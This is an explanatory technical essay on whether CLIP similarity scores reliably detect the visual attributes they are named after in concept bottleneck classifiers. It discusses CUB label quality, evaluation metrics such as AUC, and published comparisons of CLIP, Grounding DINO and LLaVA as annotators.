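# Do CLIP similarity scores detect the concepts they are named after?

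## How CLIP turns a phrase into a concept score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a score for how well they match. Since its release in 2021, researchers have built many image classifiers that use these scores. They describe visual properties in short phrases, score each image against every phrase, and use a simple formula to choose the class from the scores. This approach is appealing because it gives the classifier's reasons in words that people can read.

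A Vermilion Flycatcher has a red body and black wings. For a photograph of one, CLIP might score "a red coloured breast" at 0.29, "a red coloured wing" at 0.28, "a black coloured wing" at 0.25 and "a long orange bill" at 0.19. These numbers are invented, but CLIP does make this kind of mistake. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, observed that it tends to attribute a bird's main colour to other parts of its body. A high score for "a red coloured wing" may therefore mean that the wing is red, or only that the picture and the phrase have something in common.

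A *concept* is a visual property that people can name, such as a yellow throat. A concept that belongs to an object or a part is also an *attribute*. The *concept prompt* is the exact text that stands for the concept, and the *concept score* is the number CLIP returns for an image and that prompt. Many papers call this score a concept activation.

### Two encoders, trained on captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (512 numbers, in one common version), and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. These vectors are *embeddings*. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

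s_j = cos(E_I(x), E_T(t_j)) = E_I(x) · E_T(t_j) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t_j)‖)

Here x is the image, t_j is the j-th concept prompt, and E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders. The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Many papers write it as a plain dot product, which is equivalent when both vectors have length one. A single embedding represents the whole image, so the formula has no separate vector for the wing.

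To train the encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried to make a model predict the words of each caption. That learned slowly, so they switched to an easier task, which was to work out which text belongs to which image. Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. The model computes all N × N cosines between the images and the texts, and a softmax function turns the cosines for each image into probabilities over the texts:

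p(text j | image i) = exp(α s_ij) / Σ_m exp(α s_im)

The model also learns the scale factor α. The loss for image i is −log p(text i | image i), which is small when the image's own caption has most of the probability. Radford and colleagues averaged this loss over the batch, did the same for matching each text to its image, and took the mean of the two. Training therefore raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N false ones.

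The result also works as a classifier. A user embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." for each class and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. The best 2021 model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday object photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. So the text embeddings contain visual information, at least for the names of objects. A concept score uses the same calculation for a phrase about a property, often of one small part.

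### A match, not a probability of presence

Training shapes how CLIP's scores compare with one another, but it sets no level above which a property counts as present. Because the loss is computed from a softmax over the cosines in a batch, adding 0.1 to every cosine changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score therefore need not equal the probability that the named thing is in the picture, so a score of 0.28 for a red wing does not mean a 28% chance of a red wing.

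CLIP is trained to match each image to the caption that accompanied it on the web, and captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The caption of the flycatcher may give the species and the place without mentioning a wing. Any other caption in the batch counts as a wrong answer, even if it is also true of the photograph, and nobody labels phrases as false of an image. Using any feature of the picture that helps to pick out its caption lowers the loss, whether that feature is the colour of a wing, the habitat or the species.

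*RA-ClipScore* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, offers two further hypotheses. The first is that because texts compete inside the softmax, a dominant attribute may suppress others that occur with it. The second is that a single embedding per image leaves limited room for local detail. Both would be consistent with the flycatcher example.

A different kind of score makes the contrast clearer. *Aperture* (2026), a method for classifying satellite images, drops CLIP's cosine and puts a question to a multimodal language model (one that accepts pictures as well as text): is a thin flare stack present in this image? It then reads off the model's internal values for the answers "yes" and "no", z_1 and z_0, and computes

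p(yes | x) = exp(z_1/τ) / [exp(z_1/τ) + exp(z_0/τ)]

where τ is a temperature that controls how sharp the probabilities are. This number sets presence against absence of the same thing. In CLIP's training, a phrase competes with the captions of other images. The language model's answer can of course be wrong as well, but at least the quantity has the right form.

A concept score may still be a good detector, because a detector only needs to rank images correctly. If photographs with red wings reliably score higher than photographs without them, a few labelled examples are enough to choose a threshold. Some tendency in this direction is plausible, since texts that mention red wings presumably accompany pictures of red wings more often than chance would predict. Whether that tendency is strong enough has to be measured for each concept, but concept scores have come into use faster than they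 have been tested. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the cosine score as a standard tool for concept detection, and calls a high score for an absent concept a "hallucination".

### From human labels to CLIP scores

These classifiers are based on the *concept bottleneck model*, which first computes concept values and then predicts the class from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function, g, maps the image x to concept values, and a second, f, maps those values to a prediction, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays and on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with attribute labels. For the birds, they trained an image network as g to predict 112 attributes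 and used a single linear layer as f.

In this original version, each concept value is meant to indicate whether the concept is present. Each attribute has its own yes-or-no label, and a sigmoid function converts the network's output for that attribute into a probability, independently of the others. The average error on the attributes was about 3%. The bottleneck models were modestly less accurate at recognizing species, misclassifying 20% to 24% of the birds, depending on the training scheme, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

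The benefit was that users could *intervene*. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can replace that value with the true one and observe how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues wrote that if the predicted concepts do not match the true ones, there is no reason to expect interventions to give meaningful results.

Labels are the obstacle, because somebody has to judge every training image on every concept. For CUB's full list of 312 attributes, that comes to about 3.7 million judgements. Medical images need specialists to judge them. With CLIP, a developer can type a phrase and get a score for every image in the dataset as fast as the encoders can run. This saved enough labelling to change the field, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes CLIP as the predominant backbone for concept bottleneck models.

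Developers have used the scores in two ways. The simpler is to pass them directly to the final classifier, an option Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) offered in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method learns a direction in the embedding space from labelled examples of a concept, where these exist. Where they do not, it uses CLIP's text embedding of a word such as "stripes" as the direction and projects the image embedding onto it, which gives the cosine again when both vectors have length one. With a small 2021 version of CLIP (ResNet-50), accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, was 83.3% using phrases and 77.7% using labelled examples. The comparison is not quite even, because there were 206 phrases and only 170 labelled concepts. For CUB, the researchers used human attribute labels, and they warned that CLIP is less reliable for fine-grained or specialist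 concepts.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, automated the choice of phrases as well. Their system, LaBo, has the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cuts them into short phrases, and deletes the class names. It keeps phrases whose CLIP scores single out a few classes and that together cover varied aspects of those classes' appearance. LaBo then uses CLIP to "score their presence in an image". The score is just the dot product, and no part of the model learns to predict concepts. Averaged over eleven datasets, and with a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14), LaBo reached 63.4% accuracy from one training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on the raw image embeddings. With all the training data it fell slightly behind, at 85.7% against 87.4%.

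The other way is to train a network to imitate the scores. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) start from any image network, which need not be CLIP, and add a layer with one unit per concept. They compute CLIP's score for every training image and every phrase, then train the new layer until each unit's values over those images follow CLIP's scores for the corresponding phrase. To measure agreement, they standardise both lists of values, cube each entry and take the cosine between the results. Cubing gives the most weight to images with extreme scores. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this measure to train its concept layer.

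Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that LaBo and the post-hoc model have to run CLIP on every new image, because they apply the final layer directly to its scores. The label-free model needs CLIP only during training, but its concept values are one step further from the phrase because it imitates CLIP's scores imperfectly. To make sure their concepts are "truthful", Oikarinen and colleagues discard any unit whose agreement with CLIP falls below 0.45 on validation images. This filter compares the unit only with CLIP, so if CLIP scores the black-winged flycatcher high for a red wing, a unit that copies the error will pass.

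### The classifier and the usual reading of its weights

In all these models, the last stage is typically a *linear classifier*. For each class k it multiplies every concept score by a learned weight and adds up the products:

logit_k = Σ_j w_kj s_j

Most versions add a constant for each class. The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Developers often standardise the scores first, so that each concept has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images. A value of 2 then means the image scores two standard deviations above the average for that phrase.

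Researchers usually interpret w_kj as the importance of concept j for class k. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) treat a concept with a higher positive weight as important positive evidence for the class, and one with a weight near zero as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues likewise describe their weights as the importance of each concept in the final classification. For a single image, Oikarinen and colleagues multiply the weight by the standardised concept value and call the product the concept's contribution. In their CUB model, "a red head" made the largest contribution to recognising a Red-headed Woodpecker.

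The same arithmetic can give a misleading explanation for the flycatcher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the standardised scores are 2.0 for the red breast, 1.8 for the red wing and 0.3 for the black wing, and that their weights for the class Vermilion Flycatcher are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The contributions are then 1.2, 0.9 and 0.03. The classifier may well name the right species, but the explanation will list a red wing as the second reason.

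There is evidence that the names on the weights can be useful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP phrases as the concepts in models trained on misleading data, such as keyboard photographs that all included a cat. Thirty volunteers saw the ten phrases with the largest weights for the affected class and removed those that made no sense to them. In test images without the misleading object, average accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing the same number of phrases at random lowered it to 60.4%. The volunteers relied mainly on the words, so the words must have carried some information about what the scores measured. However, a cat beside a keyboard is a much easier case than the colour of a wing, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, since concepts interact.

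The product w_kj s_j is exactly the amount that the j-th number adds to the logit, whatever phrase is paired with that number. Calling this amount the contribution of a red wing assumes that s_j rises and falls with the redness of the wing, but Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP's scores for fine-grained bird attributes often fail to match the image.

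## Checking a score against human annotations

To test whether CLIP's score for "a yellow throat" detects yellow throats, a researcher needs photographs for which people have recorded the throat's colour. For birds, these records usually come from the CUB dataset, and their quality limits what any test can show.

### How CUB got its labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues built the dataset described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by searching Flickr for photographs of 200 species and asking several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, to check each one. Most species have about 60 photographs. The 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, most of which concern the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 colours. Workers answered one question per group, so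 a worker who ticked only "rufous" for the belly left "red" marked as absent.

Five workers marked the position of each body part, but only one judged the attributes. Koh and colleagues point out that this worker was not a bird expert, and that some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous (reddish brown). Wah and colleagues themselves warned that such labels contain more errors and more personal judgement than species labels. According to the README file of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, each attribute label comes with the time the worker took and a certainty rating from 1 (the worker could not see the part) to 4 (the answer was definite).

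Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it, and otherwise none does. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which left 112. The list of these 112 that Debole and colleagues print contains no red parts, so testing "a red coloured wing" requires the original 312 attributes.

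The vote removes random mistakes, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that it improves overall performance but can make a model less fair in some cases. The vote also removes real differences between birds. Male Red-winged Blackbirds are black, for example, while females are streaked brown. If 40 of the 60 photographs show males and 20 show females, the vote labels all 60 birds as having a black breast, which is wrong for every female, however careful the worker was. Koh and colleagues acknowledged exceptions for sex, age and hidden parts, but considered the approximation mostly true.

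Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the voted label matches the worker's label for about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels with the highest certainty discards nearly half of the pairs and raises the agreement to just 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the disagreement. In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the attribute as present and the vote removed it. In the rest, the vote added an attribute that the worker had not marked, typically because the part is out of sight. The workers' labels also contain errors. For example, one worker ticked body and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only a head.

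### What a species label lets through

Each photograph in CUB has its own original labels (*image-level*), but all photographs of a species share one set of voted labels (*class-level*). A test on CUB can prove different things depending on which labels it uses.

With class-level labels, a program that recognises the species can get all 112 answers right by looking them up in a table, without examining any bird's throat. An observer who reproduced the image-level labels exactly would get only about 82% on the same test. If a photograph shows only the head of a yellow-bellied bird, the class-level label still marks the belly as yellow, so a high score for "a yellow belly" counts as correct even though the belly is not in the picture.

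Human class-level attribute labels are nearly enough to identify a species without an image model. In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier to predict the species from these labels, and it was right 98.0% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues also worked from human labels alone, but used the image-level labels for the 112 attributes, and the best of their three classifiers reached 37.5%.

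Networks trained on such labels do use the shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues built one that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which patch had produced the score. They checked whether that patch was near the body part named in the concept, meaning within a distance of 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. After training on class-level labels, the patch was near the named part in 80% of cases for head concepts and only 18% for body concepts. After training on image-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The class-level network was mostly using the head, which is highly distinctive of the species, to score concepts about the rest of the bird.

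CLIP was not trained on CUB's attribute labels, but it could have learned a similar association from captions that name a species and describe its plumage. It may also have been trained on some of CUB's photographs, since its training images came from across the internet. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that CUB's images overlap with ImageNet and advises caution with any network trained on Flickr images. Comparing photographs within one species would remove the advantage of recognising the species, but it requires image-level labels, because class-level labels are the same for every photograph of a species.

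### Other datasets with concept labels

AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 yes-or-no attributes, according to *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). It shares a weakness with the voted CUB labels because its attributes are labeled for each class rather than each image. Every picture of a zebra has the same 85 values, even if it shows only the head.

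Three other datasets have image-level labels. RIVAL10 contains photographs in ten everyday classes, such as trucks, cats and birds. Debole and colleagues used the other two, CelebA and Shapes3d. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 attributes. Some of these are easy to check, such as eyeglasses, and others are matters of opinion, such as "attractive" or "big nose". Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes of one object in front of a wall. Its 42 concepts cover the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The labels are exact because the program that drew each scene also supplies them. However, the scenes look little like photographs, so a poor result on them may not carry over to photographs of birds.

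A dataset can also be unsuitable even when every image has labels. MIT-States describes each photograph with one pair of words, such as "red apple". Yun and colleagues note that the same apple may be ripe and round without having those labels, so a missing label does not mean that the property is absent. They therefore examined classifiers built on CLIP's scores instead of directly measuring how well CLIP predicts each property.

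### Accuracy, precision, recall and AUC

Suppose that three photographs of birds with a yellow throat score 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24 for the phrase "a yellow throat", and three without one score 0.26, 0.23 and 0.22. To turn these scores into yes-or-no answers, someone has to choose a threshold. Three common measures then compare the answers with the labels:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct.
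- *Precision* is the share of the "yes" answers that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of the images with the concept that get a "yes".

With a threshold of 0.245, the photographs at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25 get a "yes". Four of the six answers are correct, so accuracy is 67%, and precision and recall are both 2/3. With a threshold of 0.235, the photograph at 0.24 gets a "yes" too. Accuracy rises to 83%, precision to 3/4 and recall to 1. All three numbers therefore depend partly on the choice of threshold.

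*AUC* avoids that choice. The letters stand for "area under the curve", where the curve plots recall against the share of concept-free images that wrongly get a "yes" as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. For P images with the concept and N without it,

AUC = (number of pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher + ½ × number of ties) / (P × N)

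The example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, each with one photograph that shows a yellow throat and one that doesn't. The photograph at 0.27 scores higher than all three photographs without a yellow throat. Those at 0.25 and 0.24 each score higher than two of the three, but lower than the one at 0.26. The photograph with the yellow throat therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that images without the concept tend to score higher than images with it. Some of the averages that Debole and colleagues report for CLIP-based models are below 0.5, which is odd, because scores unrelated to the concepts should come out near 0.5.

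Accuracy is especially misleading for rare attributes. Koh and colleagues report that their CUB attributes have, on average, about one positive label to nine negative ones. On an attribute with that ratio, a program that always answers "absent" is 90% accurate, and if only 2 of the 200 species have the attribute, it is about 99% accurate. The same program is 88% accurate on Shapes3d, because each image has only 5 of the 42 concepts: one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape. Its recall, however, is zero, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 because a constant score ties on every pair. Debole and colleagues chose AUC over accuracy for this reason.

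Accuracy and AUC can rank the same models differently. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained and tested on image-level labels had an accuracy of 80.2% and an AUC of 0.64. Their patch-based network had a lower accuracy, 74.8%, but a higher AUC, 0.70. With class-level labels, the ordinary model reached an accuracy of 94.8% and an AUC of 0.89. Changing the labels raised its AUC by 0.25, compared with a difference of 0.06 between the two designs, so an AUC on CUB means little unless the reader knows which kind of label was used.

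Precision has a different problem, which is that it depends on how common the concept is. If r is the recall, f is the share of concept-free images that wrongly get a "yes", and π is the share of images with the concept, then

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

A detector that flags 80% of images with the concept (r = 0.8) and 10% of images without it (f = 0.1) has a precision of 89% when half of the images have the concept, 47% when a tenth do, and 4% when one in 200 does, although it is equally good in all three cases. To compare concepts fairly, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, uses normalised average precision, which combines precision over all thresholds and adjusts every concept to the same frequency.

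At a frequency of one in 200, the median was 2.3% for CUB's attributes and 65.9% for its species. Guessing would get about 0.5%. Part of this gap may exist because the attribute detectors were simple linear models on features from a small ImageNet network (ResNet-18), while the species figure came from the model that the attributes were meant to explain. Even so, such a large gap makes the species shortcut more plausible. If species are much easier to recognise than throats, a system that does well on class-level labels has probably recognised the species.

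Mistakes in the labels also affect AUC. Suppose that a share a of the images labelled "present" really lack the concept, that a share b of those labelled "absent" really have it, and that these mistakes have no connection with the score. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUC − 0.5)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a perfect detector would get an AUC of 0.85. An imperfect AUC on the image-level labels is therefore partly due to the workers' errors, and a moderate value does not prove that CLIP is a moderate detector. The formula assumes that these errors do not depend on the score, but in practice they may, for instance when a rufous belly is hard for both the worker and CLIP to identify. Still, random label noise pulls the AUC towards 0.5 and cannot push it below.

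### Comparing images and comparing phrases

AUC, as defined here, compares images for a single phrase. It measures how often a bird with a yellow throat scores higher for "a yellow throat" than a bird without one. Another test compares phrases for a single image, checking whether the concepts that are true of a bird score higher than those that are false. A score can do well on one test and fail the other, though papers often treat them as the same.

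For example, we can also use CLIP to score the six photographs against a second phrase, "feathers". All six birds have feathers, and every score is near 0.22. These numbers are again invented.

| Photograph | Yellow throat? | Score for "a yellow throat" | Score for "feathers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B | yes | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | yes | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| D | no | 0.26 | 0.22 |
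| E | no | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| F | no | 0.22 | 0.21 |

In photographs D, E and F, feathers are present and a yellow throat is absent, yet "a yellow throat" scores higher in all three. Comparing the two phrases would therefore give the wrong answer for each photograph. But the scores for "a yellow throat" are the same as before, and their AUC is still 7/9. The comparison fails because the two phrases score at different levels. A single threshold for all phrases has the same problem. At 0.235, it would detect every yellow throat but no feathers.

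Phrases have different baselines because of where their embeddings lie. If all embeddings have length one, the average score of phrase j over a set of images is

average of s_j = μ · E_T(t_j)

where μ is the average of the image embeddings. A phrase whose embedding points closer to the direction of μ scores higher on the whole set, whatever any single picture contains. The average also reflects how often the concept really occurs, but wording, length and subject can all move it. A simple way to write this is

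s_j(x) = b_j + d_j(x)

where b_j is the phrase's baseline and d_j(x) is the part that changes from image to image. When the phrase stays the same, b_j appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. When the image stays the same and the phrases differ, the baselines do not cancel, and a difference between them can outweigh the evidence in the picture.

Subtracting each phrase's average score puts the phrases on a common level, but it also removes information about how common each concept is. Scores for feathers, which are present in all six photographs, would then average zero, and so would scores for "a long trunk", which is present in none. Telling these cases apart requires some labelled images. AUC is undefined for feathers because no image lacks them.

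Comparing phrases is reasonable when CLIP is used as a classifier, as it ordinarily is, because exactly one of the class names is supposed to be right. It is also reasonable for the floor colours in Shapes3d, because the phrases have the same form and exclude one another. But concepts in general can occur together. A bird can have feathers, a yellow throat and a black wing at once, and there is no reason why one of these should score highest.

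Debole and colleagues used both comparisons when they checked CLIP's yes-or-no answers against the labels. They generally fitted a separate threshold for each concept on some of the labelled test images, which allows for different baselines. For Shapes3d, they instead took the highest-scoring concept in each group, such as the floor colours, to be present. If "lime floor" has a high baseline, it can score highest on a scene with a green floor even when CLIP ranks the scenes correctly for each colour separately. The resulting precision and recall are therefore not strictly comparable across datasets.

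For concept bottleneck models, the comparison of images is the more relevant one. In the linear classifier, replacing s_j with s_j − b_j changes the logit for class k only by

−Σ_j w_kj b_j

This amount is the same for every image, so the constant that most versions add for each class can absorb it. An unusually high or low baseline therefore doesn't harm the classifier's predictions, as long as the phrase's score rises and falls with the concept. But the baseline can still affect the explanation. If a developer multiplies the raw score by the weight, "a yellow throat" contributes 0.22 times the weight even for a bird without one. With standardised scores, that contribution is negative when the weight is positive, because 0.22 is below the phrase's average of 0.245.

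## How well the scores agree with the annotations

Two research groups, one in 2024 and one in 2025, compared CLIP's scores with human labels on several datasets. Both found weak agreement for bird attributes. Their numbers are easy to misread because neither group reports the score that guessing would get, and one doesn't define its main measure.

### Concept accuracy on three datasets

Selvaraj and colleagues tested OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open-source counterpart of CLIP with a fairly small image encoder. Without changing the model, they scored every image against the dataset's attribute names and compared the scores with the human labels. They also trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the same scores.

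| Dataset | Concepts | Difficulty, in the researchers' view | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10 | 18 | easy | 58.85% | 95.63% |
| AwA2 | 85 | medium | 49.02% | 90.14% |
| CUB | 312 | hard | 24.43% | 75.84% |

The paper doesn't define "concept accuracy". The term usually means the share of correct yes-or-no answers, but that meaning hardly fits the 24.43% given for CUB. The 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, so if a bird has about one attribute from each group, 28 attributes are present and 284 are absent. A program that always answers "absent" would be 91% accurate. At 24.43%, CLIP would have answered correctly for about 76 attributes. Even if all 76 were correct "absent" answers, CLIP would have called the other 208 absent attributes (73%) present. Such a result would mostly reflect a badly chosen threshold.

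The 24.43% figure makes more sense if the researchers took the 28 highest-scoring phrases for each photograph and counted how many were true of the bird. About 7 of the 28 would then be right, compared with 9% of phrases picked at random. This reading fits Selvaraj and colleagues' description of their result as "low yet non-trivial". It also fits their illustrations, which show each image's eight highest-scoring phrases with the wrong ones in red. However, this is a reconstruction, and other formulas could give the same number.

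If the reconstruction is right, the differences in baseline between phrases count against CLIP here, even though a linear classifier can correct for them. The level expected from guessing also depends on how many concepts a dataset has and how many of them are true of each image, so harder concepts can't explain all of the drop from 59% on RIVAL10 to 24% on CUB. On AwA2, some of CLIP's apparent mistakes may come from the labels, which are assigned per class rather than per image.

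It is also unclear what accuracy would count as good. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a model of the same type for pathology images, on photographs of white blood cells with 31 labelled attributes. PLIP's attribute accuracy was 42.56%, but a predictor trained on human labels reached only 66.11%. On CUB, the best accuracy was 63.53%, after the researchers used some of the human labels to correct the scores. So 100% is not a realistic target on either dataset, though CLIP's uncorrected scores are well below the accuracy reached with human labels.

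A small image network (ResNet-18) trained on CLIP's scores for CUB agreed with the attribute labels less than CLIP did. Its concept accuracy was 16.53% under one training scheme and 18.84% under the other. Its class accuracy (how often it named the right species) was 68.77% and 74.91% respectively, and the second figure is within one percentage point of CLIP's.

### CLIP beside two other annotators

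Debole and colleagues asked whether automatic annotators can replace human ones, and compared CLIP with two alternatives. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the image regions it matches to the phrase. LLaVA-Phi3 is a small multimodal language model that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about an image. All three received the same phrases, which were lightly edited attribute names from the datasets ("has_wing_color::white" became "white wing"). There were 112 phrases for CUB, 39 for CelebA and 42 for Shapes3d.

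To turn CLIP's scores into answers, the researchers fitted a weight w_i and a constant b_i for each concept on human labels and computed

σ(w_i s_i + b_i)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The paper says that a concept counts as present when this value is above 0, but a sigmoid's output always is, so the intended cutoff was presumably 0.5. The fitting gave CLIP some help from human labels that the other two annotators did not get.

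In the results below, precision comes first and recall second. Debole and colleagues had reported the same figures in their April 2025 preprint.

| Annotator | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

On the bird attributes, CLIP has a macro-averaged recall of 58% and a macro-averaged precision of 53%. For a single yes-or-no concept, macro averaging normally means computing precision and recall once for "present" and once for "absent", then averaging the two values of each measure. Guessing then has a recall of 50%, and so does always answering "absent". The figures therefore don't show that CLIP finds 58% of the attributes that are present or that 53% of its "yes" answers are correct, which would be impressive when only about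 one label in ten is positive.

A small calculation supports this reading for CUB. If one label in ten is positive, an annotator that gets 58% of the present attributes and 58% of the absent ones right would be correct in only 13% of its "yes" answers and 93% of its "no" answers. The mean of these is 0.53, and the macro recall is 0.58. CLIP's figures are exactly the same, as one would expect from a detector only slightly better than a coin toss.

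Shapes3d needs a different baseline because the researchers had CLIP choose one option in each group, such as one of ten floor colours. Choosing at random would give a precision and recall of about 0.12, so CLIP's 0.32 and 0.30 are well above guessing. Debole and colleagues describe the Shapes3d annotations as very poor and those on CUB as the best of the three datasets. After adjusting for guessing, however, CLIP's recall is lowest on CUB, where it covers about 16% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 21% on Shapes3d and 30% on CelebA. These percentages depend on the interpretation of "macro" given here, and the Shapes3d figures also have the largest reported spread, at 0.23.

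It isn't fair to compare CLIP with the other two annotators on birds, though they seem far better. The preprint by Debole and colleagues shows that LLaVA's prompt began by naming the class of the image. For CUB, the prompt therefore gave the species before the question of whether the bird had a yellow throat.

The researchers almost certainly used class-level labels, and knowing the species would help most with those. Their 112 attributes are the ones left after the majority vote within each species. Grounding DINO's agreement of 0.97 and 0.90 is also too high for image-level labels, since even the species vote matches the individual workers on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Such high agreement is suspicious even with class-level labels, because many photographs hide some of the parts that the labels describe. Information about the species may have reached Grounding DINO too,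 but the paper doesn't describe the queries in enough detail to tell.

CelebA offers a better comparison because its class, male or female, is much less informative about the other attributes than a bird's species is. Grounding DINO performs close to chance there. LLaVA's recall is only 0.02 higher than CLIP's, but its precision is clearly higher, at 0.69 against 0.58. These results give some reason to prefer a yes-or-no question to a similarity score, but a much weaker one than the gap on CUB does. LLaVA was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers recorded a concept as absent whenever the model failed to give a usable answer after a second prompt.

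### Concept values inside trained models

Debole and colleagues next trained complete concept bottleneck models and checked both their concepts and their predictions. LaBo uses CLIP's scores directly, the label-free model learns to imitate them, and VLG-CBM learns from Grounding DINO's detections. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on LLaVA's answers and one on human labels. On CUB the models predicted the bird's species, on CelebA the person's sex, and on Shapes3d whether the scene contained a red pill.

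The table gives the class predictions' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by the average concept AUC. Each figure is a mean over five runs, and the preprint again gives the same figures.

| Model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Label-free (CLIP) | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.31 |
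| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| LLaVA-supervised | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.17 |

The label-free model classifies birds about as well as the human-supervised one, even though its concept AUC is 0.25 and the supervised model's is 0.91. On CelebA, it is the best classifier, with a concept AUC of 0.41. Debole and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate concepts.

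The low AUC values are harder to interpret. The paper says they are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. If so, reversing all the scores on CUB would produce a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.75.

The reported result is hard to believe because the researchers fitted CLIP's weights and constants to the human labels. The fit could have given a negative weight to any concept whose ranking was reversed, which should have produced a better detector than the one they found. The journal version adds the AUC of the annotators themselves, which for CLIP is 0.25 on CUB, 0.38 on CelebA and 0.30 on Shapes3d, nearly the same as LaBo's. Debole and colleagues explain that CLIP does worse by AUC than by precision and recall on CUB because well-chosen weights and constants can produce good predictions. But AUC depends only on the order of the images, and adding a constant or multiplying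 by a positive weight doesn't change that order.

One possible explanation is that the software computed the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Random guessing would then score about the same as the share of images that have the concept, which is about 0.12 on Shapes3d and 0.1 on CUB, and the CLIP-based models would be above guessing on both datasets. Nothing in the paper confirms this explanation, and the paper's text contradicts it. But because it remains possible, the values below 0.5 shouldn't be taken as evidence that CLIP ranks images backwards.

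The human-supervised model does far better than the CLIP-based ones on both measures. Part of its lead comes from training on the same kind of labels that the researchers used to grade it. On CUB, it could also learn the species shortcut from those labels, which the CLIP-based models were not trained on. The gap therefore overstates how much better the human-supervised model detects throats and wings.

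Every model except LaBo started from an image network already trained on CUB, so it had information about the species regardless of the concept phrases. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's low F1 of 0.27 for class prediction on CUB to the lack of such a network. That can't fully explain the result, because Selvaraj and colleagues reached a class accuracy of 75.84% using only CLIP's scores. They used 312 phrases instead of 112, and their classifier could give a phrase a negative weight. LaBo uses a softmax to make all its weights positive, so a high score for "yellow throat" can never count against a species.

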